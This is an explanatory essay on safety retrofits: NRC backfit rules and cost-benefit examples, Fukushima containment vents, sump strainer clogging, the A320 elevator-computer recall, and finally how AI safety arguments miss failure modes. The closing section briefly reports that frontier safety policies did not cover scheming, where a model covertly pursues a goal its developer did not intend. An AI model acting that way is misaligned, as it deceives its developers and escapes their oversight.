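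The compliance exception covers a plant that does not meet its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or its owner's written commitments. When the NRC adopted the rule in 1985, it said the exception was for owners who had missed a known standard through an omission or a mistake of fact, not for new interpretations of a standard. The NRC used the exception in 2004 to make operators deal with clogged sump strainers, although the costs exceeded the benefits in some of the scenarios its staff had calculated, according to the NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors*.

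The other exceptions concern "adequate protection". The NRC must order any change that is necessary for adequate protection of the public, and it may not consider cost when deciding whether a change is necessary. Cost can matter only in choosing between ways to reach that level of protection, and the owner ordinarily makes that choice. In an emergency, the NRC may act first and write its justification afterwards. The five-member Commission that heads the agency may also redefine what level of protection is adequate. It has never defined adequate protection by a single number, so the commissioners have considerable discretion.

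These exceptions apply more easily to some design-basis flaws than to others. If a plant misses a standard in its licence because an engineer made an arithmetical error, the compliance exception applies fairly easily. But if the licence was based on too small an earthquake, the plant may comply with a design basis that is wrong. The NRC must then argue that protection is inadequate, or show that the retrofit is substantial and worth its cost.

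The Commission said in 1993 that "substantial" means "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree", and that it did not want this standard to block worthwhile improvements. The staff use a numerical screen for changes that make accidents less likely. Under the draft guidance in NRC's *Special Circumstances and Relationship to Other Procedural Requirements*, a proposal generally needs some other justification if it lowers the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Core damage here means damage to the nuclear fuel severe enough that radioactive material could escape and affect public health.

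After Fukushima, whether a retrofit had to pass the NRC's ordinary cost-benefit test depended on the legal basis the agency chose for ordering it. Of its four main orders, the NRC imposed two, on backup equipment and on containment vents, as necessary for adequate protection, and prepared no cost-benefit analysis for either. It imposed a third, on instruments for spent-fuel pools, by exempting itself from the backfit rule. Only the fourth, a stricter order on vents, went through the ordinary test.

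### What decides a cost-benefit calculation

Consider an invented retrofit that costs $2 million and makes core damage less likely. Its benefit to public health over the remaining life of the plant is

Δ*f* × *D* × *V* × (1 − e^(−*rL*)) / *r*

where Δ*f* is the reduction in the yearly frequency of core damage, *D* is the radiation dose to the whole population from one accident, *V* is the value of avoiding one unit of dose, *L* is the number of years left and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less. Analysts measure *D* in person-rem. If 1,000 people each receive a dose of 1 rem, the population dose is 1,000 person-rem.

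Suppose the retrofit lowers the accident frequency by 2 in 100,000 per year, and an accident would expose the population to 500,000 person-rem. The retrofit then avoids an average of 10 person-rem a year. At $2,000 per person-rem, the figure the NRC used in 2012, that is worth $20,000 a year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, 25 years of benefits are worth 17.6 times one year's benefit, or about $352,000, which is far less than the $2 million cost. The table changes one input at a time.

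| Input | Starting value | Changed value | Benefit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in core-damage frequency | 2 in 100,000 a year | 2 in 10,000 a year | $3.5 million |
| Population dose from an accident | 500,000 person-rem | 2 million person-rem | $1.4 million |
| Value of avoiding one person-rem | $2,000 | $4,000 | $0.7 million |
| Years left | 25 | 45 | $0.5 million |

Only the change in frequency makes the retrofit worth its cost. The formula multiplies frequency, dose and dollar value, so a tenfold change in any of them would have the same effect. Frequency matters most because competent analysts can disagree tenfold about how often a very rare accident will happen. The number of years matters least, since a plant can't run ten times longer than planned and discounting reduces the value of later benefits. Doubling the dollar value of a dose doesn't change the decision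 in this example, although the debate over that value attracts more moral attention.

The example counts only public health. A full analysis also includes doses to workers, damage to property and the loss of the plant, and these can exceed the health benefit.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The fourth Fukushima order concerned the containment, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor vessel. During an accident, steam and hydrogen can raise the pressure inside the containment until it fails. Operators can relieve this pressure through emergency vents (Wright 2013, *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*). If the fuel has already melted, venting releases some radioactive material to prevent a larger, uncontrolled release. All six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi and 31 American reactors had one of two General Electric containments, the Mark I or the Mark II.

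In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of those 31 reactors to fit reliable vents to help prevent core damage. The order did not require the vents to work after core damage had occurred. That November NRC staff sent the Commission a paper, SECY-12-0157, on what to do next. The supporting analysis, NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, describes four choices. The Commission could leave the March order unchanged. It could require vents that would survive the heat, pressure, hydrogen and radiation of a severe accident, for about $2 million per reactor. It could require such vents with a filter to trap radioactive material, for about $15 million. Or it could set a standard for containing radioactive material and let each owner choose how to meet it. The industry and the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred the last option, according to an industry note relayed by Kearney (2013),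 but the staff thought it would take too long.

The staff did not apply the adequate-protection exceptions. They reasoned that people could be evacuated or sheltered in time, so the danger to health was small, and the NRC did not count economic losses when it judged whether protection was adequate. The vents therefore had to pass the ordinary test. The staff's best estimates, in thousands of dollars per reactor, were as follows.

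| | Vent that survives core damage | The same with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public radiation doses avoided | 150 | 290 |
| Workers' radiation doses avoided | 11 | 19 |
| Property losses avoided off the site | 348 | 600 |
| Property losses avoided on the site | 268 | 430 |
| Installation | −2,000 | −15,000 |
| Operation | none | −1,100 |
| NRC's own costs | −27 | −27 |
| **Net benefit** | **−1,250** | **−14,788** |

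(The NRC's document prints the last total as −14,778, which is not what its rows add up to.)

Both options cost more than their benefits are worth, by a factor of 2.6 for the stronger vent and 12 for the filtered one. Compared with the stronger vent alone, the filter adds $14.1 million in costs and about $560,000 in benefits, a ratio of 25 to 1. Comparing each option only with doing nothing hides this ratio, because the filtered vent's benefits then include those the cheaper vent would provide by itself. The NRC's draft guidance allows an optional extra in a package of requirements only if it makes the whole package more cost-beneficial. On these figures, that rules out the filter, unless trapping radioactive material is considered the purpose of the package and the filter is therefore not optional.

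The estimates assume that core damage happens at each reactor twice in 100,000 years. The staff also tried a frequency ten times as high, which they treated as roughly the upper end of the uncertainty. At that frequency, the stronger vent has a net benefit of $5.7 million, but the filtered vent still has a net cost of $2.7 million. The filtered vent has a net benefit, of $353,000, only if the value of a person-rem also doubles to $4,000.

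For all 31 reactors over 25 years, the lower frequency means a 1.5 per cent chance of at least one core-damage accident, and the higher one means about 14 per cent. Past operation can't show which is closer to the truth. If all 31 had run for 40 years without core damage, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the frequency is below about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, a limit more than ten times the higher figure.

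The size of the release was almost as uncertain. In one of the staff's central simulations, an accident contaminated 72 square kilometres and caused $850 million of offsite property damage. In a much harsher one, where water inside the containment trapped little of the radioactive material, the economic loss was $33 billion. A filter that prevented all of that loss would repay its extra cost if each reactor had about a 1 in 41,000 chance of such an accident per year. The staff's best estimate for core damage was 1 in 50,000, so on this assumption the filter nearly breaks even. The Japanese government has put the cost of the three meltdowns at Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. But the filter might also cost more than the staff assumed, since some of the people they consulted expected $30 million to $45 million.

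### The staff's case and the Commission's answer

The staff admitted that the filter's estimated benefits did not justify its cost, but recommended it anyway. Their main argument was defence in depth, the practice of providing several independent barriers so that a mistake about one does not lead to disaster. Containment matters most when earlier safety measures have failed in ways that nobody expected, which is also when risk estimates are least reliable. In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the containment held and very little radioactive material escaped. At Fukushima, evacuation kept people's radiation doses low but could not prevent contamination of the land. The staff's other considerations included hydrogen control, accidents at several reactors at once, and the filters that some foreign plants had fitted after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

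This is a reasonable argument for a strong containment, especially against flaws that the original analysis missed. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because the staff could not quantify these considerations, and the same reasoning could support a $2 million vent, a $15 million filter or a $100 million replacement. One way to make the reasoning more precise is to calculate how much the unquantified benefits would have to be worth to justify each option. Across all 31 reactors, that is about $39 million for the stronger vent, or $1.25 million per reactor, and nearly $460 million for the filtered vent. The commissioners could then have debated whether cleaner land and protection against unknown failures were worth that much.

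On 19 March 2013 the Commission chose the stronger vent and told its staff to study filtering further through the slower process of rulemaking (NRC 2013). The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear reported that NRC chairwoman Allison Macfarlane was the only commissioner to support ordering filters immediately. One of the group's campaigners called the decision "a flat out denial of public safety". Two officials of the industry lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, told Power Magazine that the issue was technical. They said that if molten fuel reached the containment floor, operators had to get water onto it or radioactive material would escape anyway.

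The NRC issued the resulting order, EA-13-109, in June 2013, although it too had failed the staff's quantified test. The NRC later listed the order's net cost as $50 million to $77 million for the Mark I reactors and $45 million to $100 million for the Mark II, and recorded that defence in depth and similar considerations had justified it. The Commission accepted the staff's kind of argument for the cheaper measure but not for the expensive one, which was defensible given the ratio of 25 to 1 for the filter alone.

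Two years later the staff changed their minds. *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius, 2015) reported their new analysis to the Commission. A detailed model of how a long power failure could lead to core damage gave a lower frequency than the generic one the staff had used before. The staff also found that adding water prevented molten fuel from breaching the containment in many scenarios, much as the industry had said, and that radioactive material could bypass a filter in some. Even without filters, the risk that any individual would die of cancer was less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal. The staff proposed to require a means of adding water but no filters. In August 2015 the Commission ended the rulemaking and left the 2013 order as it was.

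The new analysis was better evidence than the old one because it examined the input that mattered most. But part of the improvement came from retrofits that the NRC had already ordered, since the model included the benefit of portable pumps and generators. Each retrofit leaves less risk for the next one to remove, so an expensive measure is harder to justify if the regulator considers it last. This smaller benefit is a sound reason to reject the measure, provided that the earlier retrofits work as well as assumed in the model.

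The analysis did not settle the disagreement about which effects to count. Filters would still reduce the amount of land evacuated and the number of people displaced. The safety goal was based on each person's risk of death, so it excluded those effects. An accident could displace a whole town for years and barely change that risk, because moving people away keeps it low. According to Satorius, most countries were requiring filters for most of their plants and seemed to consider it enough that filters would reduce the harm from a severe accident. The American staff discounted the same benefit by the low probability that the filters would be needed.

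### Britain, Europe and Japan

Under British law, an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth is therefore still compulsory. The law sets no fixed ratio, but at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that a measure could be required even if it cost about twice its benefits where the risk to the public was low, and ten times where it was high.

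A British regulator applying those ratios to the American figures could well have required the stronger vent, at 2.6 to 1, but probably would not have required the filter, at 12 to 1 with the vent or 25 to 1 alone. But British regulators normally look first at established good practice, and an operator that wants to do less has to explain why. That is harder to justify once most comparable plants abroad have filters, whatever the ratio.

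European Union law uses the ten-yearly safety review to narrow the gap between old and new nuclear plants. A 2014 directive set the objective that new reactors should prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid radioactive releases that are large or come too early for people to take shelter. Operators of existing reactors must use this objective as a reference and make reasonably practicable improvements, but they do not have to meet it in full. The weakness of this rule is that national regulators can interpret "practicable" strictly or generously.

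Japan went furthest in requiring retrofits. A 2012 law let the regulator apply new standards to reactors that already had licences, and the standards took effect in July 2013. Operators had to meet them before restarting, with no test of whether each change was worth its cost at an old plant. For boiling-water reactors, the standards included filtered vents. The regulator can allow time for a change, but it enforces the deadline. Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant in March 2020 because it missed the deadline for finishing a backup control facility intended for use after a terrorist attack.

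This answers the neighbours' complaint that they bear the same risk from an old plant as from a new one, but it has large costs. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and their owners have since decided to close 21 of them, including all ten in Fukushima prefecture. Others stood idle for years while the country burned more imported gas and coal. An owner who must either meet the standard or lose the plant also has a strong motive to distort the evidence. Chubu was in that position when it fabricated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant.

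| Regime | When an old plant must have the retrofit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It is needed for adequate protection or compliance, or is substantial and worth its cost | The owner, and its customers where a state regulator lets it raise prices |
| Britain | Always, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | The operator, and inability to pay is no defence |
| European Union | It is reasonably practicable, judged against the objective for new plants | The operator, which in France is state-owned, so taxpayers share the cost |
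| Japan | A new standard applies to the plant and any time allowed has run out | The utility, and its customers through electricity prices |

The people who pay for a retrofit are often different from those who benefit. In the American estimates for the filtered vent, about a third of the benefit came from avoiding harm to the plant and its workers, and the rest went to people outside the plant. American insurance arrangements would have provided about $12 billion after an accident in 2012. Beyond that, Congress would have had to charge the industry more or use public money. An owner that considered only its own losses would therefore buy too little protection, even if it calculated them perfectly, which is a good reason for a regulator to make the decision.

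### The American rules under revision

The American system is now changing. Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 requires what NRC (2026) describes as a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The NRC published its main proposal on reactor licensing in July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. In July it planned to publish the final rule on 29 December 2026. By September the date had moved to 26 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

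The proposal does not appear to change the backfit test. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes the proposal's 17 main provisions, and none of them changes the requirement for a substantial increase in protection at a justified cost, or the exceptions to it. Under one provision, the NRC could no longer order changes to newer standardised designs in order to make plants more alike. A further rule on licensing and operational oversight is due in March 2027.

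The result could change even if the test stays the same. The NRC proposes to renew operating licences for up to 40 years at a time instead of 20, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. If a plant has 45 years left instead of 25, the benefits of a retrofit rise by about 40 per cent at a 3 per cent discount rate. Owners would also find it harder to argue that an old plant will soon close. The NRC would have reason to redo the calculation for retrofits it rejected because it assumed a short remaining life.

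Another proposal could instead make retrofits harder to justify. The NRC wants to drop its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". That requirement rests on the view that even very small doses carry some risk of cancer. Much of the calculated harm from a reactor accident comes from small doses to large numbers of people over many years. If the NRC also stopped counting such doses in its cost-benefit analyses, the calculated health benefit of many retrofits would shrink.

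The licensing proposal would also define a "design basis event" for the first time in the NRC's general definitions, to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". That could save effort now spent on remote possibilities. Its effect on design-basis flaws will depend largely on who decides what is credible and how easily new evidence can change that decision. In 2008, for example, TEPCO's managers doubted the estimate of a 15.7-metre wave. The NRC is also reducing its use of independent advice on such questions from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In November 2026 it issued a final rule on the committee's role, as reported alongside Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). It had earlier listed the rule in its plans as a "rescission" of the committee's functions.

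## Carrying out a retrofit and checking that it works

A retrofit order does not reduce risk until someone installs the change, and the change may then fail to work or introduce a new fault. The American nuclear industry learned this slowly from the strainers that keep debris out of a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. The NRC declared clogged strainers a safety issue in 1979, closed the issue in 1985, reopened it in the 1990s and closed it again in 2019.

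### How a strainer clogs

When a large pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, the cooling water bursts out in a jet that tears insulation off nearby pipes. Emergency pumps replace the lost water from a storage tank. As the tank runs low, the pumps switch to the sump, the low point of the containment building where the spilled water collects, and recirculate that water through the core. The water carries shredded insulation, paint flakes and dirt towards the sump. A strainer, a metal screen with small holes, stops most of this debris before it reaches the pumps.

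The debris builds up on the strainer as a mat, and the water loses pressure as the pumps pull it through. If the pressure at a pump's inlet falls far enough, the water there boils without getting any hotter. Bubbles form and collapse inside the pump, which loses flow and can wreck itself. Engineers call this cavitation. A pump is safe from it as long as this margin stays above zero:

margin = *H* − *F* − *D* − *R*

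*H* is the height of the water surface above the pump's inlet, *F* is the pressure lost to friction in the pipes, *D* is the pressure lost across the debris and *R* is the pressure the pump requires, all in metres of water. The formula is based on the cautious assumption that the sump water is close to boiling and that pressure in the building does not add to the margin. Suppose the water surface is 7 metres above the inlet, friction in the pipes reduces the pressure by 1 metre and the pump requires 5 metres. With a clean strainer the margin is 1 metre, so the pump will start to cavitate if a mat of debris reduces the pressure by more than 1 metre.

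Water passes through a larger strainer more slowly, and the same debris forms a thinner mat on it. In slow flow, the pressure loss across the mat is proportional to the water's speed multiplied by the mat's thickness. Both are inversely proportional to the strainer's area, so doubling the area cuts the loss to a quarter. This rule assumes that the mat is uniformly porous. It fails when fine particles fill the gaps between the fibres, because even a thin mat can then block the water.

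### Barsebäck

On 28 July 1992, operators were restarting unit 2 of Sweden's Barsebäck plant after its annual shutdown. The plant had boiling-water reactors, whose emergency pumps draw water through strainers from a large pool inside the containment. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992), a leaking pilot valve caused a safety valve to open and release steam into the containment. The steam knocked 440 pounds of metal-jacketed mineral wool off nearby equipment, and about half of it washed into the pool. The two strainers in use, out of five, partly clogged. About an hour after the valve opened, one pump showed signs of cavitation. The operators flushed the strainers by reversing the flow and shut the reactor down safely.

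The plant's owner had concluded in its safety analysis that the strainers would not need flushing in the first 10 hours after a pipe break. In the actual event they needed it after about an hour, even though conditions were milder than in the accident analysed. The reactor was at 1 or 2 per cent power and less than half its normal pressure, and the steam came from an open valve. A broken main pipe would probably have stripped off more insulation.

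Sweden's regulator kept Barsebäck 2 and four reactors of similar design shut until their owners had solved the clogging problem. The NRC sent American operators a notice that required no action. It had earlier concluded from its own research that the risk of clogging did not justify a backfit. It admitted that the event was directly relevant to that research and began to reconsider its conclusion.

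### The first closure and the reopening

The NRC declared clogging an unresolved safety issue in January 1979 and closed the issue in October 1985, according to its *Issue 191*. The agency's *Discovery of Sump Performance Issue* says that new plants would have to meet stricter guidance, but owners of existing plants had to consider it only when they modified the plant, for instance by changing the insulation. The NRC had based its decision on the information and engineering tools of the late 1970s and early 1980s. After Barsebäck and several events at American boiling-water reactors, research found ways of clogging that the staff had not considered in 1985. Operators also found that failing paint inside the containment could add to the debris.

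The NRC settled the question of clogging for boiling-water reactors in 2001. It had opened Generic Safety Issue 191 for pressurised-water reactors in 1996. That September it considered the issue "nearly-resolved" because its staff had a plan to deal with it, but two years later it made the issue a high priority. In July 2001, staff finished calculations for 69 cases representing the American fleet and concluded that clogging was a credible danger.

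The NRC let the plants keep running until each one had been evaluated. In 2003 it asked operators either to confirm that they met the rules or to describe interim measures, which typically included training crews to recognise a clogged strainer and to delay the switch to the sump. It judged that these measures, together with what it knew, justified continued operation. A rough calculation shows how much that judgement depended on the frequency of pipe breaks. Suppose 69 reactors ran for seven years before they had larger strainers, a total of 483 reactor-years. If a break that could clog a strainer happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 5 per cent. If it happens once in 100,000, the chance was about 0.5 per cent, which would make the NRC's decision much easier to defend. Sweden had an easier choice, because it had only five reactors to stop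 and a strainer at one of them had just clogged.

In 2004 the NRC told operators to evaluate their sumps and report what they would change. By September 2005 every operator had promised to enlarge or otherwise modify its strainers, except at three plants where they had been modified within the previous five years. That same month, the NRC warned operators of a new problem. In laboratory tests that ended in August, researchers had reproduced the warm chemical solution that would fill a sump after an accident. Substances dissolved from insulation, metal and other materials had reacted to form solids that could fill the gaps in a mat of fibre, so larger strainers might not be enough.

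Some fibre would also pass through the strainer holes and reach the reactor core. There it could collect at the fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that hold the fuel, and restrict their cooling. The NRC accepted a simple demonstration of safety from plants where less than 15 grams of fibre could reach each assembly. For a core with 193 assemblies, the limit is 2.9 kilograms in total. If 87 kilograms of fine fibre arrived at the strainers, they could let through no more than about 1 part in 30 to stay within that limit.

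### South Texas calculates the risk instead

The operator of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, began with the conventional fix of installing larger strainers. According to *Generic Safety Issue 191*, by Billings, Kaspar and Kee, it replaced strainers of 56 square feet with strainers of 1,880 square feet. By the square rule, that would reduce the pressure loss from a uniform mat of debris more than a thousandfold. The operator then tested the new strainers with the largest load of debris it expected.

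That load depended on how far from a break the jet would destroy insulation. Engineers express this distance as a multiple of the broken pipe's diameter. The operator had assumed 7 diameters for its fibrous insulation, but the accepted figure rose to 17 after the tests. A sphere with a radius of 17 diameters has (17/7)³, or about 14, times the volume of one with a radius of 7. The debris would not necessarily increase by as much, because insulation is not spread evenly through a containment building, but the tests no longer covered the worst breaks.

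Replacing the insulation would have been expensive and would have exposed workers to radiation. The operator proposed to calculate the risk of leaving it in place, and the NRC made South Texas the trial case for this approach. The engineers first tried to simulate every break in detail. By 2014 NRC staff doubted that the existing tests could support the formulas for pressure loss, and a new test programme might have taken many years. The engineers switched to a simpler method:

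1. Take the amount of fine fibre that the strainers had handled in the test, which was 191.78 pounds (87 kilograms).
2. For each of about 628 places where a pipe might break, find the smallest break that would produce more fibre than that.
3. Assume that any break at least that large damages the core.
4. Add up the yearly frequencies of those breaks.

The added frequency of core damage is Σ *Fᵢ*(*dᵢ*), where *dᵢ* is the size of the smallest failing break at place *i*, and *Fᵢ*(*dᵢ*) is the yearly frequency of breaks there that are at least as large. At 575 of the places, no break could produce too much fibre. For the other 53, the sum is 1.5 in 10 million per year, which counts as "very small" under NRC guidance. The NRC asked more than 390 formal questions and approved the method on 11 July 2017.

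The method's great advantage is that engineers do not have to predict how a strainer behaves beyond the tested load, because they count every such case as a failure. Its weak point is the estimated frequency of large breaks, which relies heavily on expert judgement because no American reactor has had one.

According to Billings and colleagues, the approval saved about $43 million and 176 rem of radiation dose to workers. Both figures are the team's own, and two of its three members worked for the plant's operator, but a rough check supports the claim about radiation. Suppose core damage would expose the public to 2 million person-rem, the higher figure in the earlier retrofit example. Removing an annual risk of 1.5 in 10 million at two reactors for 25 years would then avoid an average of 15 person-rem. Workers would have been certain to receive nearly 12 times that dose. For the new insulation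 to reduce the total dose, the true risk would have to be about 12 times the estimate. An error that large is possible for such rare events, and the comparison leaves out contaminated land, but it shows that a retrofit can do more harm than the flaw it corrects.

### What the NRC closed in 2019

The industry had tried to close the issue earlier, in April 2010, when its representatives told the NRC's commissioners that their changes had resolved the safety problem. They proposed relying on the high likelihood that somebody would notice a leak before a major pipe broke. NRC staff rejected this proposal, which would have removed the accident from the calculation without showing that the strainers would work if it happened.

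In July 2019 the NRC closed Issue 191, reasoning that blocked strainers were no longer a safety concern because all the affected operators had installed larger ones. The NRC reported that 19 reactors had met the 15-gram limit and had nothing left to resolve. About 20 others had only partial closure letters, under which the effects of debris inside the reactor vessel "remain an open issue". These reactors were at about a dozen plants that the NRC did not list as due to shut down.

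The closure is defensible as an administrative step, because strainers had been a problem for the whole fleet and the NRC could now pursue the remaining question plant by plant. There was also some evidence that fibre in the core was less dangerous than feared. In the South Texas engineers' computer model, a single unblocked assembly out of 193 let in enough water to keep the fuel's metal casing below 800°F. But a strainer is meant to keep water flowing to the core, and the NRC had not yet accepted a complete demonstration that the strainers would do this at the reactors with only partial closure letters. A reader who saw only the word "closed" could easily have missed this.

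The NRC also excused plants that were about to close. In February 2017 it told the owner of Palisades, in Michigan, that the company did not have to take further action on strainers. Palisades closed in 2022, but a new owner got approval in 2025 to return it to operation. An exemption that depends on a closing date should lapse when the date changes.

A regulator can close a safety issue more reliably by recording which function it now accepts as safe, which units that covers and which assumptions would reopen the question if they changed. For South Texas, the assumptions would include the tested 191.78 pounds of fibre and the 17-diameter distance. An engineer who later wanted to add fibrous insulation, or who read new research on jets, would then know that the safety case was affected. The NRC reasonably closed the issue in 1985 with the knowledge it had, but it looked again only after strainers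 clogged at a working reactor.

### The A320 recall

A software update can correct a fault across a whole fleet in days, but it can also spread a new one just as widely. The Airbus A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The elevators, at the tail, push the nose up or down.

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The movement lasted four or five seconds and probably began as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other, according to preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after the aircraft had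 lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

JetBlue first treated the event as a part failure. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that mechanics identified the second ELAC as the cause, replaced it and cleared the system for service after a successful test. Replacing the computer would have fixed a manufacturing fault, but if the new one ran the same software, it had the same design flaw.

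On 28 November Airbus told operators that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Airbus warned in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computer did not have the problem, nor did a different model of the computer. The same day, European and American regulators issued emergency directives requiring airlines to correct each affected aircraft before its next passenger flight.

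About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025). On about two-thirds of the fleet, mechanics spent around two hours reloading the previous software version, according to the Greek news site Reporter. Others, mainly older aircraft, needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some of the computers could not be reloaded in place, and some aircraft lacked the loading equipment, so mechanics had to swap both computers for units that already carried the older version.

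L104 was itself a safety retrofit, installed by Airbus under a programme to improve aircraft beyond the legal standard. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) listed it under better protection against dangerous flight conditions. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) explains that one function in that category delays a stall by limiting how far the nose can rise after other protections have failed. L104 may or may not have included that function, but an upgrade meant to make the aircraft safer had introduced a new way to fail, much as the 737 MAX's load reduction device can fill a cockpit with smoke.

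### What investigators have found since

Official accounts have not confirmed the computer's role. The NTSB's factual account, available in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of the board's records, cites a preliminary assessment by Airbus that identified a concern with the computer's software design as a "possible contributing factor". It describes the investigation as ongoing and does not mention solar radiation. Eight months after the recall, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its emergency order with a permanent one. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still describes a malfunction of the computer as only a possible contributing factor and gives no cause for the malfunction.

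Radiation can flip single bits in a computer's memory, and safety engineers wondered how older software could prevent the problems this causes. One contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, suggested that a decision in the new program might depend on a stored value that radiation could corrupt more easily than anything in earlier versions. A flipped bit does no harm if the program soon overwrites it or checks it against a second copy, so the same hardware could be safe with one version of the software and unsafe with another. This makes Airbus' explanation plausible, but only tests or the investigation can confirm it.

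The recall was still a sound decision. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, at three hours and $255 of labour each. It had no figure for parts, and the disruption to passengers cost far more than the labour. But the possible harm was the loss of an airliner, and the airlines could return to software with years of service behind it, so they did not need to be certain of the cause.

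### Testing the fix and looking for side effects

The most useful test of a retrofit recreates the mechanism that caused the problem. A functional test on the ground, like the one JetBlue's mechanics ran, can show only that the computer works in ordinary conditions. For the A320, engineers could expose computers running L104 and the older version to the same particle beam, or corrupt the same stored values in each, and see which one moves the elevators. Airbus may have done this, but its notice to operators gives a conclusion without any test results.

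Confirming the fix in service would take much longer. Suppose L104 caused one dive in every 5 million flights. By the 3/*n* rule, the airlines would need 15 million flights without a dive to show with 95 per cent confidence that the older version caused dives less often. If 6,000 aircraft each make five flights a day, that would take 500 days.

A test can also mislead if it recreates the wrong mechanism or applies too little force. Some reactor operators used a manufacturer's tests to argue that a pipe break would produce less debris than the NRC assumed. After examining the method, NRC staff told the industry in March 2010 that the tests did not support the claim. The industry ran new tests in 2011 using a method that the staff found generally acceptable. At South Texas, the tests were sound for the load the engineers had chosen, but that load later proved too small. A reviewer should therefore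 check the test conditions as carefully as the results.

Looking for new failure modes takes a separate effort, because the people who design a fix naturally concentrate on the failure it is meant to prevent. They also need to consider what the new part does when it fails and how it changes the parts around it. In the South Texas tests, for example, the share of fibre that a strainer caught depended on how much it had already collected. If a thicker mat filters better, the larger strainers would protect the pumps but increase the risk to the fuel, because spreading the debris over a larger area lets more fibre through to the core.

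A rollback has side effects too, since it removes the newer version's improvements. Airbus gives pilots a similar warning about flight computers in general. Some later ELAC software makes tail strikes and hard landings less likely, and a crew may rely on that improvement when their aircraft has an older version. Airbus compares this to driving a car that you wrongly believe has anti-lock brakes.

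### Counting the copies and correcting the safety case

Somebody also has to know which copies have the fix. Airbus told mechanics to read each ELAC's part number before starting and again after loading new software, to confirm that the loading had worked. It asked airlines to report completion within a week. Regulators also prohibited anyone from installing L104 on corrected aircraft or on aircraft that had never been affected. A spare computer in a storeroom may still carry the old software, so without this rule a mechanic could put L104 back on a corrected aircraft.

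A completion rate should also be based only on the copies that might need work. The FAA's directive covered 2,007 American aircraft, of which only about 550 might have needed work. Counting all 2,007 would make the fleet seem 73 per cent corrected before any work began. With the A320s, a few uncorrected aircraft posed little danger, because they could fly only without passengers and only to a place where mechanics could correct them. In a slower programme, uncorrected copies usually stay in service, and the last few per cent may belong to the owners least able to do the work.

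The remaining task is to correct the safety case and the instructions that depend on it. The South Texas operator prepared changes to its licence conditions and safety analysis report along with the new calculation. EASA's July 2026 directive gave airlines seven days from 22 July to amend the flight manuals of affected A320s if they had not already done so. Airbus had issued the underlying instructions around the time of the recall, so some crews may have had correct manuals months earlier. But the clarified binding requirement came long after the software had changed.

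EASA's July directive also allows airlines to fit other ELACs that Airbus has approved, as long as they do not run L104. A rollback can work even if nobody fully understands the fault, because the older version has a service record. Airbus will presumably want to restore the protections that L104 provided eventually, and the version that does so will have no such record. Unless its engineers know exactly how L104 failed, they could build the same weakness into it.

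## Where safety arguments for AI systems have missed failure modes

AI developers also release a system only after concluding that it is safe enough, although they seldom set out the whole argument in one document. For a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what such models can do, the design basis consists of the uses the developer intends, the threats it has listed, the tests it runs before release, and its assumptions about the model's surroundings, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running.

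The list of threats usually comes from a company's frontier safety policy. In it, the company names the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and promises to test for them. Companies typically run these tests during training and before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests are the nearest thing AI has to load cases, but they cover only "some narrow threats under some circumstances", according to *Safety cases explained*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong.

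A policy's list of threats can also become outdated as models gain new capabilities. OpenAI published its first frontier safety policy in December 2023, when its latest public model was GPT-4. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that OpenAI's later models showed dangerous capabilities that the policy did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. He also cites other researchers' complaint that frontier safety policies had no clear mechanism for regular updates.

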